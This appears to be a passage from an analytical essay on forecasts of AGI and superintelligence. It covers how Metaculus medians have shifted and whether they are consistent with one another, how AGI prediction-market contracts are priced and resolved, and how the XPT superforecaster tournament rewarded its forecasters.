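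The two interval questions have fewer readings. The earliest reading for superintelligence, about 10 months, comes from the forum thread *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, which also gives 2038 for strong AGI. The strong AGI median fell from 2057 to 2031 between 2022 and 2023, so the thread probably dates from that period.

**Months after weak AGI**

| Source and date | Oracle AGI | Superintelligence |
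|---|---|---|
| *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, probably 2022 or 2023 | – | about 10 |
| Metaculus, before July 2025 | 19.7 | 42.2 |
| Metaculus, undated | 21.2; 239 forecasters | – |
| Metaculus, 28 Oct 2025 | 22.4 (5.02 to 159); 240 forecasters | 32.6; 332 forecasters |
| Metaculus, 30 Oct 2025 | – | 32.8 (9.46 to 135); 332 forecasters |
| Metaculus, 26 Oct 2026 | – | 28.1 (8.45 to 117); 357 forecasters |

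The page's contents fit the October 2026 date. It lists a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May 2026 as resolved and shows 682 comments on the weak AGI question, up from 617 on 20 June.

Small changes in these tables mean little. The weak AGI median moved by 20 days between 28 and 30 October 2025, which a few users could have caused by updating their forecasts.

### The collapse of 2022 and 2023

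The largest change came within about a year, when the strong AGI median fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 and the weak AGI median fell from October 2042 to January 2026. During that period OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). The Decoder says advances in language models are "probably" why the forecasts moved. This is a reasonable inference, but the article quotes no forecasters on their reasons.

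Before that, according to users who followed the chart, the weak AGI median had risen from a low of about 2032 in the second half of 2020 to about 2047 by October 2021, then dropped to 2036 in spring 2022. Some of them linked the drop to new research papers, including Google's paper on its language model PaLM. Others thought the median dropped because discussion of those papers had brought new people to the question.

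The second explanation is plausible because the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month, around the time of the drop. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 70 newcomers would have held about 88% of the weight and could have lowered the median by years on their own.

Between February and August 2025, the strong AGI median moved from April 2030 to July 2032, and the same problem affects this shift. The question gained 242 forecasters in those months, and they would have held about 95% of the weight if nobody else had updated. Some earlier forecasters surely did update, but the published medians don't show how much of the shift came from them and how much from the new forecasters.

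### A year of drift, then a fall

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the weak AGI median moved from 2 May 2027 to 23 August 2028, nearly 16 months later in a little over 12 months. Disappointing news might explain the shift, but the news links on Metaculus' question pages are not evidence of what forecasters read or believed, because software selects them. In late October 2025, for example, the page for the superintelligence question linked to a Business Insider article in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AI agents would take a decade to work properly.

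A year passing without a qualifying system could explain the whole drift. The July 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of one before 28 December 2025 and a 50% chance before 2 May 2027, which implies roughly a 36% chance before late July 2026. If none appeared by then, the new median would be the date that splits the remaining 64% in half. This is the 68% point of the original forecast, somewhere in late 2028 or 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was slightly earlier, so forecasters could have reached it without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

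Most of the drift reversed over the next three months. By 26 October 2026, the weak AGI median had moved almost a year earlier and the strong AGI median about two years earlier. The October page gives no reasons, but because both questions moved in the same direction, the cause was more likely general news about AI, or an influx of people with shorter timelines, than a change to one question's wording. Discussion also increased, with the weak AGI question gaining 65 comments in the four months to 26 October, compared with 52 in the previous eight months.

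### Why some of the probability lies in the past

In the October copy, the lower quartile for weak AGI was 23 September 2026, 33 days before the date of the copy. This may be reasonable, because the question can resolve to a past date, and a user who thinks an existing model could already pass the four tests should put some probability on past dates.

Another possible reason is that people leave old forecasts standing. If someone in July gives September 2026 a 20% chance, that 20% is still there in October unless she updates her forecast. Metaculus withdraws forecasts automatically, but by default only after 10% of a question's lifetime. For the weak AGI question, that is 18 years, so a forecast made in January 2026 could stand until about the start of 2044. Users can choose a shorter period in their settings.

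The shape of the curves may also contribute. Suppose a user draws a single symmetric hump with a median one year from now and an upper quartile two years from now. By symmetry, her lower quartile is today, so she has put a 25% probability on dates that have already passed, perhaps without intending to. She could avoid this by making the curve lopsided or adding a second hump, but that takes more effort.

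Old forecasts are probably not the main reason. The lower quartile was four to six months later than the date of the copy in July, August and October 2025 and in June 2026. It was earlier than the date of the copy only during a period when the median moved by almost a year, which must have taken dozens of new or updated forecasts. Many of the people with the most weight in October had therefore probably forecast since July. Even so, a forecast from August can be out of date by late October, and we can't tell from the quartiles alone how many users really believed that a qualifying system already existed.

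### The shorter range for strong AGI

In August 2025, the strong AGI question was due to close on 24 December 2199, with 1.4% of the probability after that date. In Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026, the chart ends in 2079, so Metaculus had apparently shortened the range by about 120 years.

The change should not affect the median or quartiles by itself. If the upper end stays open, the probability assigned to dates between 2080 and 2199 moves into the "later than the range" category. But the change could affect forecasts indirectly if users respond to the shorter range by drawing their curves closer to the present.

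The strong AGI forecast shows some sign of this. Between 30 October 2025 and 20 June 2026, its upper quartile moved four years earlier, from June 2045 to June 2041, while the upper quartile for weak AGI moved later, from May 2031 to March 2032. But the strong AGI median moved only four months, from June 2033 to February 2033, and the lower quartile moved about five months later, which cutting off distant dates would not cause. So at most, the shorter range seems to have reduced the probability on distant dates and left the headline date almost unchanged. It also doesn't explain the fall to November 2030, because the chart already ended in 2079 several months before that fall.

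The shorter range would also make forecasts expire sooner, because a tenth of the question's lifetime is now about six years, down from 18. Forecasts from August 2020 would have started to expire in August 2026, but they had almost no weight by then.

### A much smaller crowd for superintelligence

About 1,800 people have forecast weak AGI, but only 357 have forecast the time from there to superintelligence, and as of October 2025, 240 had forecast the time to oracle AGI. The smaller groups are unlikely to be random samples of the larger one. People who answer a question about superintelligence probably take the idea more seriously than those who skip it, and they may expect a faster transition. Adding the 28.1 months to the weak AGI date therefore combines the views of two different groups.

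The superintelligence forecast also relies on fewer active forecasters. If all 357 forecasts still counted, the newest 24 or so would carry half the weight. The question gained only 25 forecasters and two comments in the year to October 2026. Unless earlier forecasters came back to update, some of those 24 could be almost a year old and predate most of the 2026 changes in the weak AGI date. The fall from 32.8 to 28.1 months is therefore weak evidence that forecasters in general now expect a faster transition.

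## Whether the four forecasts are consistent with one another

The AGI questions may take decades to resolve, but anyone can already check whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. Someone who gives a horse a 30% chance of winning a race and a 20% chance of finishing in the top three has made a mistake regardless of the result, because a horse that wins also finishes in the top three.

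Let *W* be the date of weak AGI, *G* the date of strong AGI and *S* the date of superintelligence. For every date *t*, consistent forecasts should satisfy two rules:

P(*S* ≤ *t*) ≤ P(*W* ≤ *t*)

P(*S* ≤ *t*) ≤ P(*G* ≤ *t*)

The chance of superintelligence by any date cannot exceed the chance of weak AGI or the chance of strong AGI by that date, so each quartile for superintelligence must fall on or after the same quartile for weak AGI and for strong AGI.

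The rule about weak AGI holds almost automatically, because Metaculus asks how many months after weak AGI superintelligence will arrive. The rule about strong AGI depends on the definitions. A superintelligence must be able to do any task that humans could do in 2021, and at least some humans can complete each of the strong AGI tests, so it should pass all of them. The one exception is that a superintelligence may delegate to robots it has designed, while strong AGI requires a single unified system. But a superintelligence must also be able to design AI at a professional level, so it could presumably build a unified system soon afterwards.

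A forecaster who breaks these rules scores worse than she could have, whatever happens. Suppose she puts 50% on superintelligence by 2030 and 40% on strong AGI by 2030. Replacing both numbers with their average, 45%, would improve her total Brier score in every possible case.

| What has arrived by 2030 | Total score with 50% and 40% | Total score with 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.410 | 0.405 |
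| Strong AGI only | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Both | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The published forecasts seem to contain this kind of mistake. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus medians were 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 28.1 months for the interval from weak AGI to superintelligence. Adding them puts superintelligence at 6 January 2030, ten months before the strong AGI median of 8 November 2030. Taken literally, these dates imply that an AI that can do everything the best humans can do would arrive before one that can assemble a model car.

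### Why medians do not add

The sum is misleading because the median of a total generally differs from the total of the medians. As a simple example, each forecast can be reduced to three equally likely values, its lower quartile, median and upper quartile. If the length of the interval is independent of the date of weak AGI, this gives nine equally likely dates for superintelligence.

| Weak AGI arrives | Superintelligence 8.45 months later | 28.1 months later | 117 months later |
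|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sep 2026 | Jun 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jun 2036 |
| 3 Sep 2027 | May 2028 | Jan 2030 | Jun 2037 |
| 1 Nov 2029 | Jul 2030 | Mar 2032 | Aug 2039 |

The median is the fifth date in order, July 2030, which is six months later than the simple sum. Both forecasts are lopsided. A short interval is about 20 months shorter than the median interval, while a long one is 89 months longer. An early date for weak AGI makes little difference if the interval is long.

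Using only three points also leaves out everything beyond the quartiles, including the longest delays. Smooth, roughly lognormal curves that match the same quartiles move the median for superintelligence to about the start of 2032, more than a year after the strong AGI median, though the exact date depends on the shape of the curves. So the apparent mistake disappears if the date and the interval are independent.

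The long tail has an even larger effect on averages. The three values for the interval have a mean of 51 months, almost twice the median. The true mean must be higher still. In July 2025, when the median was 29.9 months, Metaculus showed a 12.1% probability of an interval longer than 600 months. Even if every interval were as short as the published figures allowed, the mean would be

0.25 × 8.15 + 0.25 × 29.87 + 0.129 × 120 + 0.121 × 600 ≈ 98 months

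Taking the shortest quarter as zero gives over eight years, for a forecast whose headline figure is two and a half. Means can be added, unlike medians, but they can't be used here because the event may never happen.

### When an early start and a short interval go together

Independence is a strong assumption. If weak AGI comes early because AI research is moving fast, the same speed would probably shorten the next stage. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists shortages of computing power and fundamental limits of current methods among the problems that could both delay AGI and lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence. It adds that these problems might appear only after AGI, in which case they would lengthen the gap without delaying AGI, and AGI's early arrival would be a poor guide to the gap's length.

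The three-point example can include a moderate link of this kind:

| If weak AGI arrives | Chance of 8.45 months | Chance of 28.1 months | Chance of 117 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| In the middle | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Late | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Each interval is still equally likely overall, so the published forecasts have not changed. But early dates for superintelligence are now more probable. The probability is 20% for June 2027, 10% each for May 2028 and January 2029, and 13% for January 2030. These add up to 53%, so the median is again January 2030.

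In the extreme case, an earlier arrival of weak AGI always comes with a shorter interval. Adding the matching quartiles of the two forecasts then gives the exact quartiles of their sum.

| Forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, date and interval fully linked | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Aug 2039 |
| Superintelligence, date and interval independent (smooth curves) | mid-2028 | about the start of 2032 | about 2041 |
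| Strong AGI | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 |

If the date and the interval are fully linked, superintelligence comes nine or ten months too early at the lower quartile and the median. If they are independent, all three quartiles are in the right order. Metaculus does not ask its users how closely they think the two are linked, so we can't tell from the published figures alone whether the forecasts conflict.

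The forecasts are consistent under at least some possible links between the date of weak AGI and the interval from then to superintelligence. For example, there is a 25% chance that weak AGI arrives after 1 November 2029 and a 50% chance that the interval exceeds 28.1 months. Even if these two outcomes never happen together, superintelligence has at least a 25% chance of arriving by March 2032. Strong AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving by then, so there is no contradiction. The other combinations of quartiles don't force a contradiction either.

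A later date for weak AGI could also mean a shorter remaining interval. If weak AGI is officially late only because nobody ran the Atari test, AI will have kept improving in the meantime and the remaining interval will be short. Pairing the latest date with the shortest interval, and the earliest with the longest, gives July 2030, January 2030 and June 2036. The median is July 2030, the same as when the date and interval are independent. I would guess a mixture of positive and negative links, but most of the uncertainty about AI seems to concern the speed of research, which suggests a positive link overall and a modest inconsistency between the forecasts.

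### A reversal that readers noticed years ago

In the thread from 2022 or 2023 that gave a ten-month interval to superintelligence, a forum user asked how weak and strong AGI could be eleven years apart. Someone replied that this was an inconsistency people had already pointed out at least twice. A later forum post, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, found 57 months between the medians for weak and strong AGI, and an interval of 25.8 months to superintelligence.

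| Source | Weak AGI median plus interval | Strong AGI median | Apparent reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread, 2022 or 2023 | about 2028 | 2038 | about 10 years |
| *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* | Jun 2028 | Jan 2031 | over 2½ years |
| Metaculus, 30 Oct 2025 | Jul 2030 | Jun 2033 | almost 3 years |
| Metaculus, 26 Oct 2026 | Jan 2030 | Nov 2030 | 10 months |

The explanation about medians, which a commenter on the later post gave, can account for a surprising amount. Assuming smooth curves and independence, the October 2025 quartiles give a median for superintelligence of around mid-2033, level with strong AGI. But the same effect seems unlikely to have produced a ten-year reversal when the median interval was only ten months.

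The difficulty of robotics is a good reason to expect a long wait between weak and strong AGI, but it can't explain why superintelligence would come before strong AGI. *Forecasting AGI* reports that AI was still far from meeting the robotics criterion for strong AGI, which involves assembling a model car. The superintelligence question requires top-level physical sport and cooking, which are much harder for a robot, so anyone who expects robotics to delay strong AGI should expect it to delay superintelligence at least as much.

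Delays in testing also do little to reconcile the forecasts, because the strong AGI question can resolve without a test and to a past date. Once people had recognised a superintelligence, they would have little reason to deny that strong AGI had been achieved. A later date for weak AGI does not change the sum of that date and the interval after it, because each month added to the date shortens the interval by a month.

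A better explanation is that different groups of forecasters answered the questions. Suppose 350 people expect weak AGI in 2027, strong AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029. Another 1,500 expect them in 2028, 2033 and 2045, but skip the superintelligence question. Each person's forecasts are consistent, but the published medians would be 2028 for weak AGI, 2033 for strong AGI and 24 months for the interval between weak AGI and superintelligence. Together, these medians seem to put superintelligence in 2030, three years before strong AGI.

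Recent movements fit this account. In July 2026, with the interval at about 30 months, the apparent reversal would have been around 20 months. By late October the reversal had halved, mostly because the strong AGI median moved two years earlier while the weak AGI median moved one year earlier. A change of that size in three months is easier to explain by who had forecast recently on each question, or by which forecasts were out of date, than by the definitions, which presumably stayed the same.

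Careless reading could have a similar effect. The title of the superintelligence question begins "After a (weak) AGI is created", and a hurried reader could easily skip "(weak)" and estimate the time from human-level AI. The interval would then run from strong AGI, and adding 28.1 months to the strong AGI median gives March 2033, which puts superintelligence after strong AGI. Even *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* expresses uncertainty about which definition of weak AGI the interval question used, and treats the question's end point as the same as strong AGI.

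Forecasts about the aftermath of AGI also suggest that people have different systems in mind. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that five years after AGI, 39.7% of the US population would be employed and the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year. The forecast on the interval question implies that an AI that can do any human task would more likely than not exist by then. Slow adoption could reconcile the employment and growth forecasts with the interval forecast. But only 28 people had answered the employment question and 35 the growth question, so their forecasts may just reflect the views of a different group.

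Nobody has much reason to correct these inconsistencies. One commenter on the forum post compared them to an unexploited opportunity for arbitrage, which is profit from a mismatch between prices. But Metaculus users can't buy or sell anything, so a user who spots a mismatch can only enter her own forecast, for a few points that she may never receive.

### Oracle AGI and superintelligence

The oracle and superintelligence forecasts can be compared directly because both measure time from weak AGI. If "oracle" is read broadly enough to include every superintelligence, each quartile for oracle AGI must be no later than the matching quartile for superintelligence.

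| Date and forecast | Lower quartile (months) | Median (months) | Upper quartile (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, oracle AGI | 4.5 | 19.7 | 119 |
| Late 2024, superintelligence | 12.1 | 42.2 | 142 |
| Late October 2025, oracle AGI | 5.0 | 22.4 | 159 |
| Late October 2025, superintelligence | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 |

In the late 2024 copies from Metaculus, all three pairs are in the right order. By October 2025, the upper quartiles for the oracle and superintelligence were in the wrong order. Metaculus then showed a 25% chance that an oracle would take more than 159 months and a 25% chance that superintelligence would take more than 135 months.

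This would be reasonable on the stricter reading, in which an oracle can only answer questions. A forecaster who thinks developers might skip such a system could put most of her probability on an oracle arriving soon and the rest, still a large share, on a very long wait. The published forecast has roughly that shape.

The movement between the two dates is harder to explain this way. The median for superintelligence moved more than nine months earlier, while the median for oracle AGI moved almost three months later. News of AI progress should have moved both earlier. The oracle question had 240 forecasters. If all their forecasts were still active, the newest 20 or so would hold half the weight, and a handful of people with an unusual view of what companies will build could have moved the upper quartile alone.

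## Prediction markets on AGI

A Metaculus user who notices that two forecasts conflict can only add her own forecast. On a prediction market, she could buy the contract that looks too cheap, sell the one that looks too expensive, and profit if the prices become consistent. Such trading is supposed to keep prices accurate. The best-known AGI contracts are on Kalshi and Polymarket, which use real money, and on Manifold, which uses a play currency called mana (written Ṁ).

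### From a price to a probability

The standard contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. People read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance, because a buyer at that price breaks even on average when the true chance is 60%. According to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026), the Congressional Research Service reports that this is the usual reading when a market is liquid, meaning people can trade easily without moving the price. A "No" contract pays $1 if the event does not happen, so the two prices should add up to about $1.

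The reading becomes less reliable when the contract takes years to settle. Suppose a trader believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and a contract on it settles at the end of that period. Her expected payout is 50 cents. But if safe assets pay 4% a year, 50 cents would grow to 61 cents by then, so 50 cents is too much to pay. The most she should pay is

$0.50 / 1.04⁵ ≈ $0.41.

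The same calculation applies to the No contract. She will bet against AGI only if No costs 41 cents or less, which means Yes costs at least 59 cents. When Yes costs between 41 and 59 cents, she does better to stay out, and her opinion has no effect on the market.

| Her estimate | Most she will pay for Yes | Most she will pay for No | Yes prices at which she stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1¢ | 78.1¢ | 4.1¢ to 21.9¢ |
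| 50% | 41.1¢ | 41.1¢ | 41.1¢ to 58.9¢ |
| 90% | 74.0¢ | 8.2¢ | 74.0¢ to 91.8¢ |

If nearly everyone thinks an event has a 5% chance, a few enthusiasts can hold its price at 20 cents, and nobody has a financial reason to push it back down. The price of a very likely event can likewise stay too low. Long-dated prices can therefore stay closer to 50 cents than traders' actual probability estimates.

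A platform can remove this bias by paying interest on the money in open contracts, as Kalshi began doing in 2024. Traders can also sell before the contract settles, but their profit then depends on what other traders will pay.

### Thin trading

Trading costs also allow pricing errors to persist, because correcting them may not be profitable. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed a 66% chance of a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so the pair cost almost $1.06 and would pay $1. Only a trader whose estimate was above 68.3% or below 62.7% could expect a profit. For another outcome, displayed at 7%, the range without a profitable trade ran from 3.2% to 11.1%, so the error could be large relative to the probability.

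AGI contracts attract very little money. By 3 June 2026, people had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had achieved AGI, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. By comparison, Fortune reported that bets on the 2026 football World Cup final came to $5.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket.

Traders bet on AI questions that will be settled soon. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article from about December 2025, says bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million the week before. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says more generally that markets neglect questions that are slow, conditional or hard to settle, because there are fortunes to be made on sports. Questions about AGI are slow and hard to settle, and those about superintelligence are often also conditional.

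### What the contracts ask

A Manifold user called RemNi created a separate yes-or-no market on AGI for each year up to 2048. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* requires a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can, including learning quickly and learning from experience. Somebody must also announce the system publicly before the deadline. The criteria include no test, so the result depends on the judgement of whoever resolves the market.

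The Manifold market *AGI When?* resolves to the year when an AI exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The human participants must do their best to show that they are human. One trader took "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, human participants with science PhDs, and interviews lasting hours.

The real-money contracts depend on company announcements rather than a definition of AGI. Polymarket's 2025 contract was on whether OpenAI or an official representative would announce that OpenAI had created AGI, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*. Kalshi's version, reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, likewise depends on OpenAI announcing that it has attained AGI. Another Kalshi contract covers any company. Its rules, given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, require a company to state explicitly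 that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not count.

### The prices, and what happened in 2025

The February 2025 figures below come from Alvin Ånestrand's comparison of AGI markets on Forecasting AI Futures.

| Date | Platform | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Manifold | AGI before 2026 | 14% |
| Feb 2025 | Manifold | AGI before 2028 | 47% |
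| Feb 2025 | Manifold | AGI before 2029 | 57% |
| Feb 2025 | Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 24% |
| Feb 2025 | Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 27% |
| 1 Nov 2025 | Manifold | AGI before 2026 | 1.1% |
| about Dec 2025 | Kalshi and Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | 11% to 15% |
| Apr 2026 | Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 15% |
| Apr 2026 | Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | 26% |
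| Apr 2026 | Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44% |
| 3 Jun 2026 | Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 12% |
| Jun 2026 | Kalshi | Any company announces AGI before 2029 | 64% |
| Jun 2026 | Kalshi | Any company announces AGI before 2030 | 71% |
| Jun 2026 | Kalshi | Any company announces AGI before 2031 | 73% |

OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025. In the last trades Struct lists for the Polymarket contract, Yes sold for 0.1 cents, effectively a No. Trading volume over the contract's life was about $358,000.

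Someone who bought No for 73 cents in February 2025 made 37% in less than a year. Having money tied up until the contract settled explains little of that return, because a trader who was certain of No would have kept betting until Yes fell to about 3 cents. Either traders thought an announcement was a real possibility, or too few confident sceptics bothered to bet. We can't tell which from the outcome, because an event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times in four, and the contracts on both platforms covered the same event.

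The price for an announcement in 2026 hardly moved between December 2025 and June 2026. If only the time remaining had changed, a 13% chance in December would have fallen to about 8% by June. Traders had evidently come to think an announcement somewhat more likely, although a four-point difference is small for a market with so little trading.

Kalshi's prices on whether any company will announce AGI imply a 19% chance of a first announcement during 2029 if nobody has made one before, but only a 7% chance during 2030. There is no obvious reason why companies would become so much less likely to claim AGI, so thin trading is the more plausible explanation.

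### Why an announcement is a different event

A company's announcements depend on its contracts and marketing as well as on what it has built. Under OpenAI's earlier deal with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, and the two companies had reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. Reaching AGI would also have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). The companies removed that condition on 27 April 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 whatever OpenAI builds.

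Ånestrand thought OpenAI might announce AGI as marketing, so he assumed the announcement price overestimated the chance of AGI itself. The Manifold figure for AGI in 2025 was indeed about ten points lower than the announcement prices. Announcement prices could also underestimate the chance of AGI, because a company could build it and avoid the word. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* that he had been about to call AGI "an irrelevant marketing term".

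Days later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked about AGI, he replied, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he also said people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes a post in which he then hedged, dating the start of the new era to "this model, the last one, or the next one".

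Outside researchers were not persuaded. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle benchmark Astra had almost completed, said such a score does not prove AGI. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his definition of AGI.

A contract on announcements has to settle on what Brockman said, regardless of Astra's abilities. Under Polymarket's 2025 contract, the president of OpenAI surely counts as an official representative, but a personal opinion does not clearly count as a company announcement. Kalshi's any-company rules are stricter, and "the AGI era" would probably not satisfy them. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* accepted a claim by any top OpenAI executive and named Brockman as an example. That market would probably have resolved Yes if he had spoken a year earlier.

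Polymarket's contract for 2026 appears to have stayed open, because four days after the launch the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still referred to bettors' views on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. The April and June prices in the table all predate Brockman's remarks, so they are a poor guide to the chance of an announcement now.

### Who decides the outcome

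Polymarket settles disputes through a system called UMA, in which a proposed outcome stands unless someone challenges it. Polymarket's *Market Resolution* describes a market about Andy Byron, chief executive of the company Astronomer. On 18 July, traders proposed an outcome twice, and others disputed it both times. Astronomer confirmed his resignation the next day and the price went to 100 cents, but nobody could submit a new proposal until the old disputes had cleared.

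Under the rules of the 2025 AGI contract, the main source is information from OpenAI, and "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". The 2026 contract relies on several sources without a tie-break, according to ClearMarket's entry. If OpenAI's statements and press coverage conflicted, traders would be betting on how the people settling the dispute interpret the rules.

On Manifold, RemNi deleted their account, leaving dozens of markets without anyone to interpret them. A moderator, who disclosed that he was betting heavily on No, suggested using the criteria of *AGI When?* instead. Some traders objected that they had bet No because they did not expect a Turing test to count. Others discussed a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. One trader answered that such a system might do the job but not learn quickly, and RemNi's text requires both.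 Another opposed cancelling the markets because that would take back profits people had already made.

RemNi also left yearly markets on superintelligence, with deadlines from 2027 to 2035. The moderator thought these would be easier to judge because everyone would recognise "incomprehensible machine gods". A trader replied that the markets clearly did not define superintelligence that way.

The problem with Manifold's *AGI When?* market is that the test may never be held. Manifold displayed an "expected" year of 2038 on 7 March 2026 and 2046 on 9 May. This year is a mean, and the last option, "2049", covers 2049 or later. If the other years averaged 2032 on both dates, the probability on the last option rose from 35% to 82%. Total volume was Ṁ1.1 million on both dates, so less than about Ṁ100,000 in trades moved the expected year by eight years.

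Traders could hardly have become that much more pessimistic about AI in two months. One of them had sold his shares because the market can resolve Yes only if somebody organises the test and a leading company builds a model that poses as human, which companies train their models not to do. If others came to agree with him, the later date is weak evidence of when AI will be able to pass.

A contract that settles in 2030 also depends on its platform still operating then. On 24 September 2026, New York's attorney general and Polymarket sued each other (The Business Times, *New York, Polymarket sue each other*, 2026). New York accuses the company of running an unlicensed gambling business, while Polymarket says only the federal regulator has authority over it. Federal appeals courts disagree on the issue, which may go to the Supreme Court.

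### What play money changes

The 4% calculation does not apply directly to Manifold traders, because they can't lose their savings or move their mana into government bonds. They still have a reason to avoid slow markets, since mana in a 2040 contract can't be used for bets that pay out next month. With less at stake, enthusiasts may also bet on hunches they would not back with cash.

Play-money and real-money markets on the same 2025 OpenAI announcement gave similar probabilities at first. Early that year, Manifold's play-money market stood at 23%, close to Kalshi's 24% and Polymarket's 27% in February. Then one trader bet Ṁ500 on No, half a new user's starting balance, and moved Manifold's market to 15%. The lower figure proved more accurate, even though Manifold's rules made a Yes easier to reach. But a single small bet caused the whole change, and one question isn't enough to tell whether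 play money or real money produces better forecasts.

Real-money prediction markets can be inaccurate even a day before the outcome. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, examined Kalshi's odds on the eve of 645 US primary elections. HR NEWS reports that in the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than the prices implied. This is a single analysis by an advocacy group, but the cost of tying up money until a contract settles can't explain errors so close to settlement.

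Real-money markets attract people with inside information. The Information reports that companies are trying to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. An OpenAI employee might know about an announcement weeks in advance, and her trades could make the price more accurate as the date approaches. She has much less of an advantage in predicting whether AGI will exist in 2035.

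## Superforecaster tournaments and teams

In 2022, Philip Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which people with good forecasting records and people with expert knowledge debated for four months. The tournament offered prizes that did not depend on waiting decades for an outcome, whereas traders put little money into questions that take decades to settle and Metaculus users earn almost nothing for answering them well. Hadshar writes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the XPT produced the first superforecaster forecasts of AI timelines with an incentive for accuracy.

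### How the tournament worked

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described plans to team superforecasters with specialists in existential risks (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future), mainly from AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. The tournament had 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the 59 questions were about the next three years and others about the rest of the century.

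The tournament had four stages and began with private forecasts. Superforecasters and experts then debated in separate online groups. Next, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which participants again submitted individual forecasts. Each team also wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

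According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn money by making arguments that persuaded others, accurately forecasting events that would resolve soon, or correctly guessing other people's forecasts. Answers to questions about 2050 or 2100 could not be checked soon enough, so participants were rewarded for guessing other people's forecasts instead.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

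The third kind of prize uses reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into groups and reward each person for coming close to another group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that someone who expects the other group to work carefully can best predict its median by working out the right answer herself.

In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can guess 0 with no work, find 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling. All three win if they give the same number, whether that number is 0 or 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by answering 500 million, so they have to do the modelling too.

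The method can also reward forecasters for giving conventional answers. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, but expects the other group's median to be 5%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.0625 for stating 30% and none for stating 5%. The Brier score, where lower is better, creates an opposite incentive of the same size. Her expected score is 0.21 if she states 30% and 0.2725 if she states 5%.

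She may also care about being right for its own sake. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster reports

*f* = (α*b* + π*m*) / (α + π),

where *b* is her own belief, *m* is the forecast she expects from others, α measures how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. With equal weights, the forecaster in the example would report 17.5%. The model avoids this distortion by assuming that she expects others to be right on average, so that *m* equals *b*.

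Karger and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that superforecasters have been well calibrated in past tournaments. But that record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, and a participant could reasonably think that superforecasters as a group are wrong about AGI.

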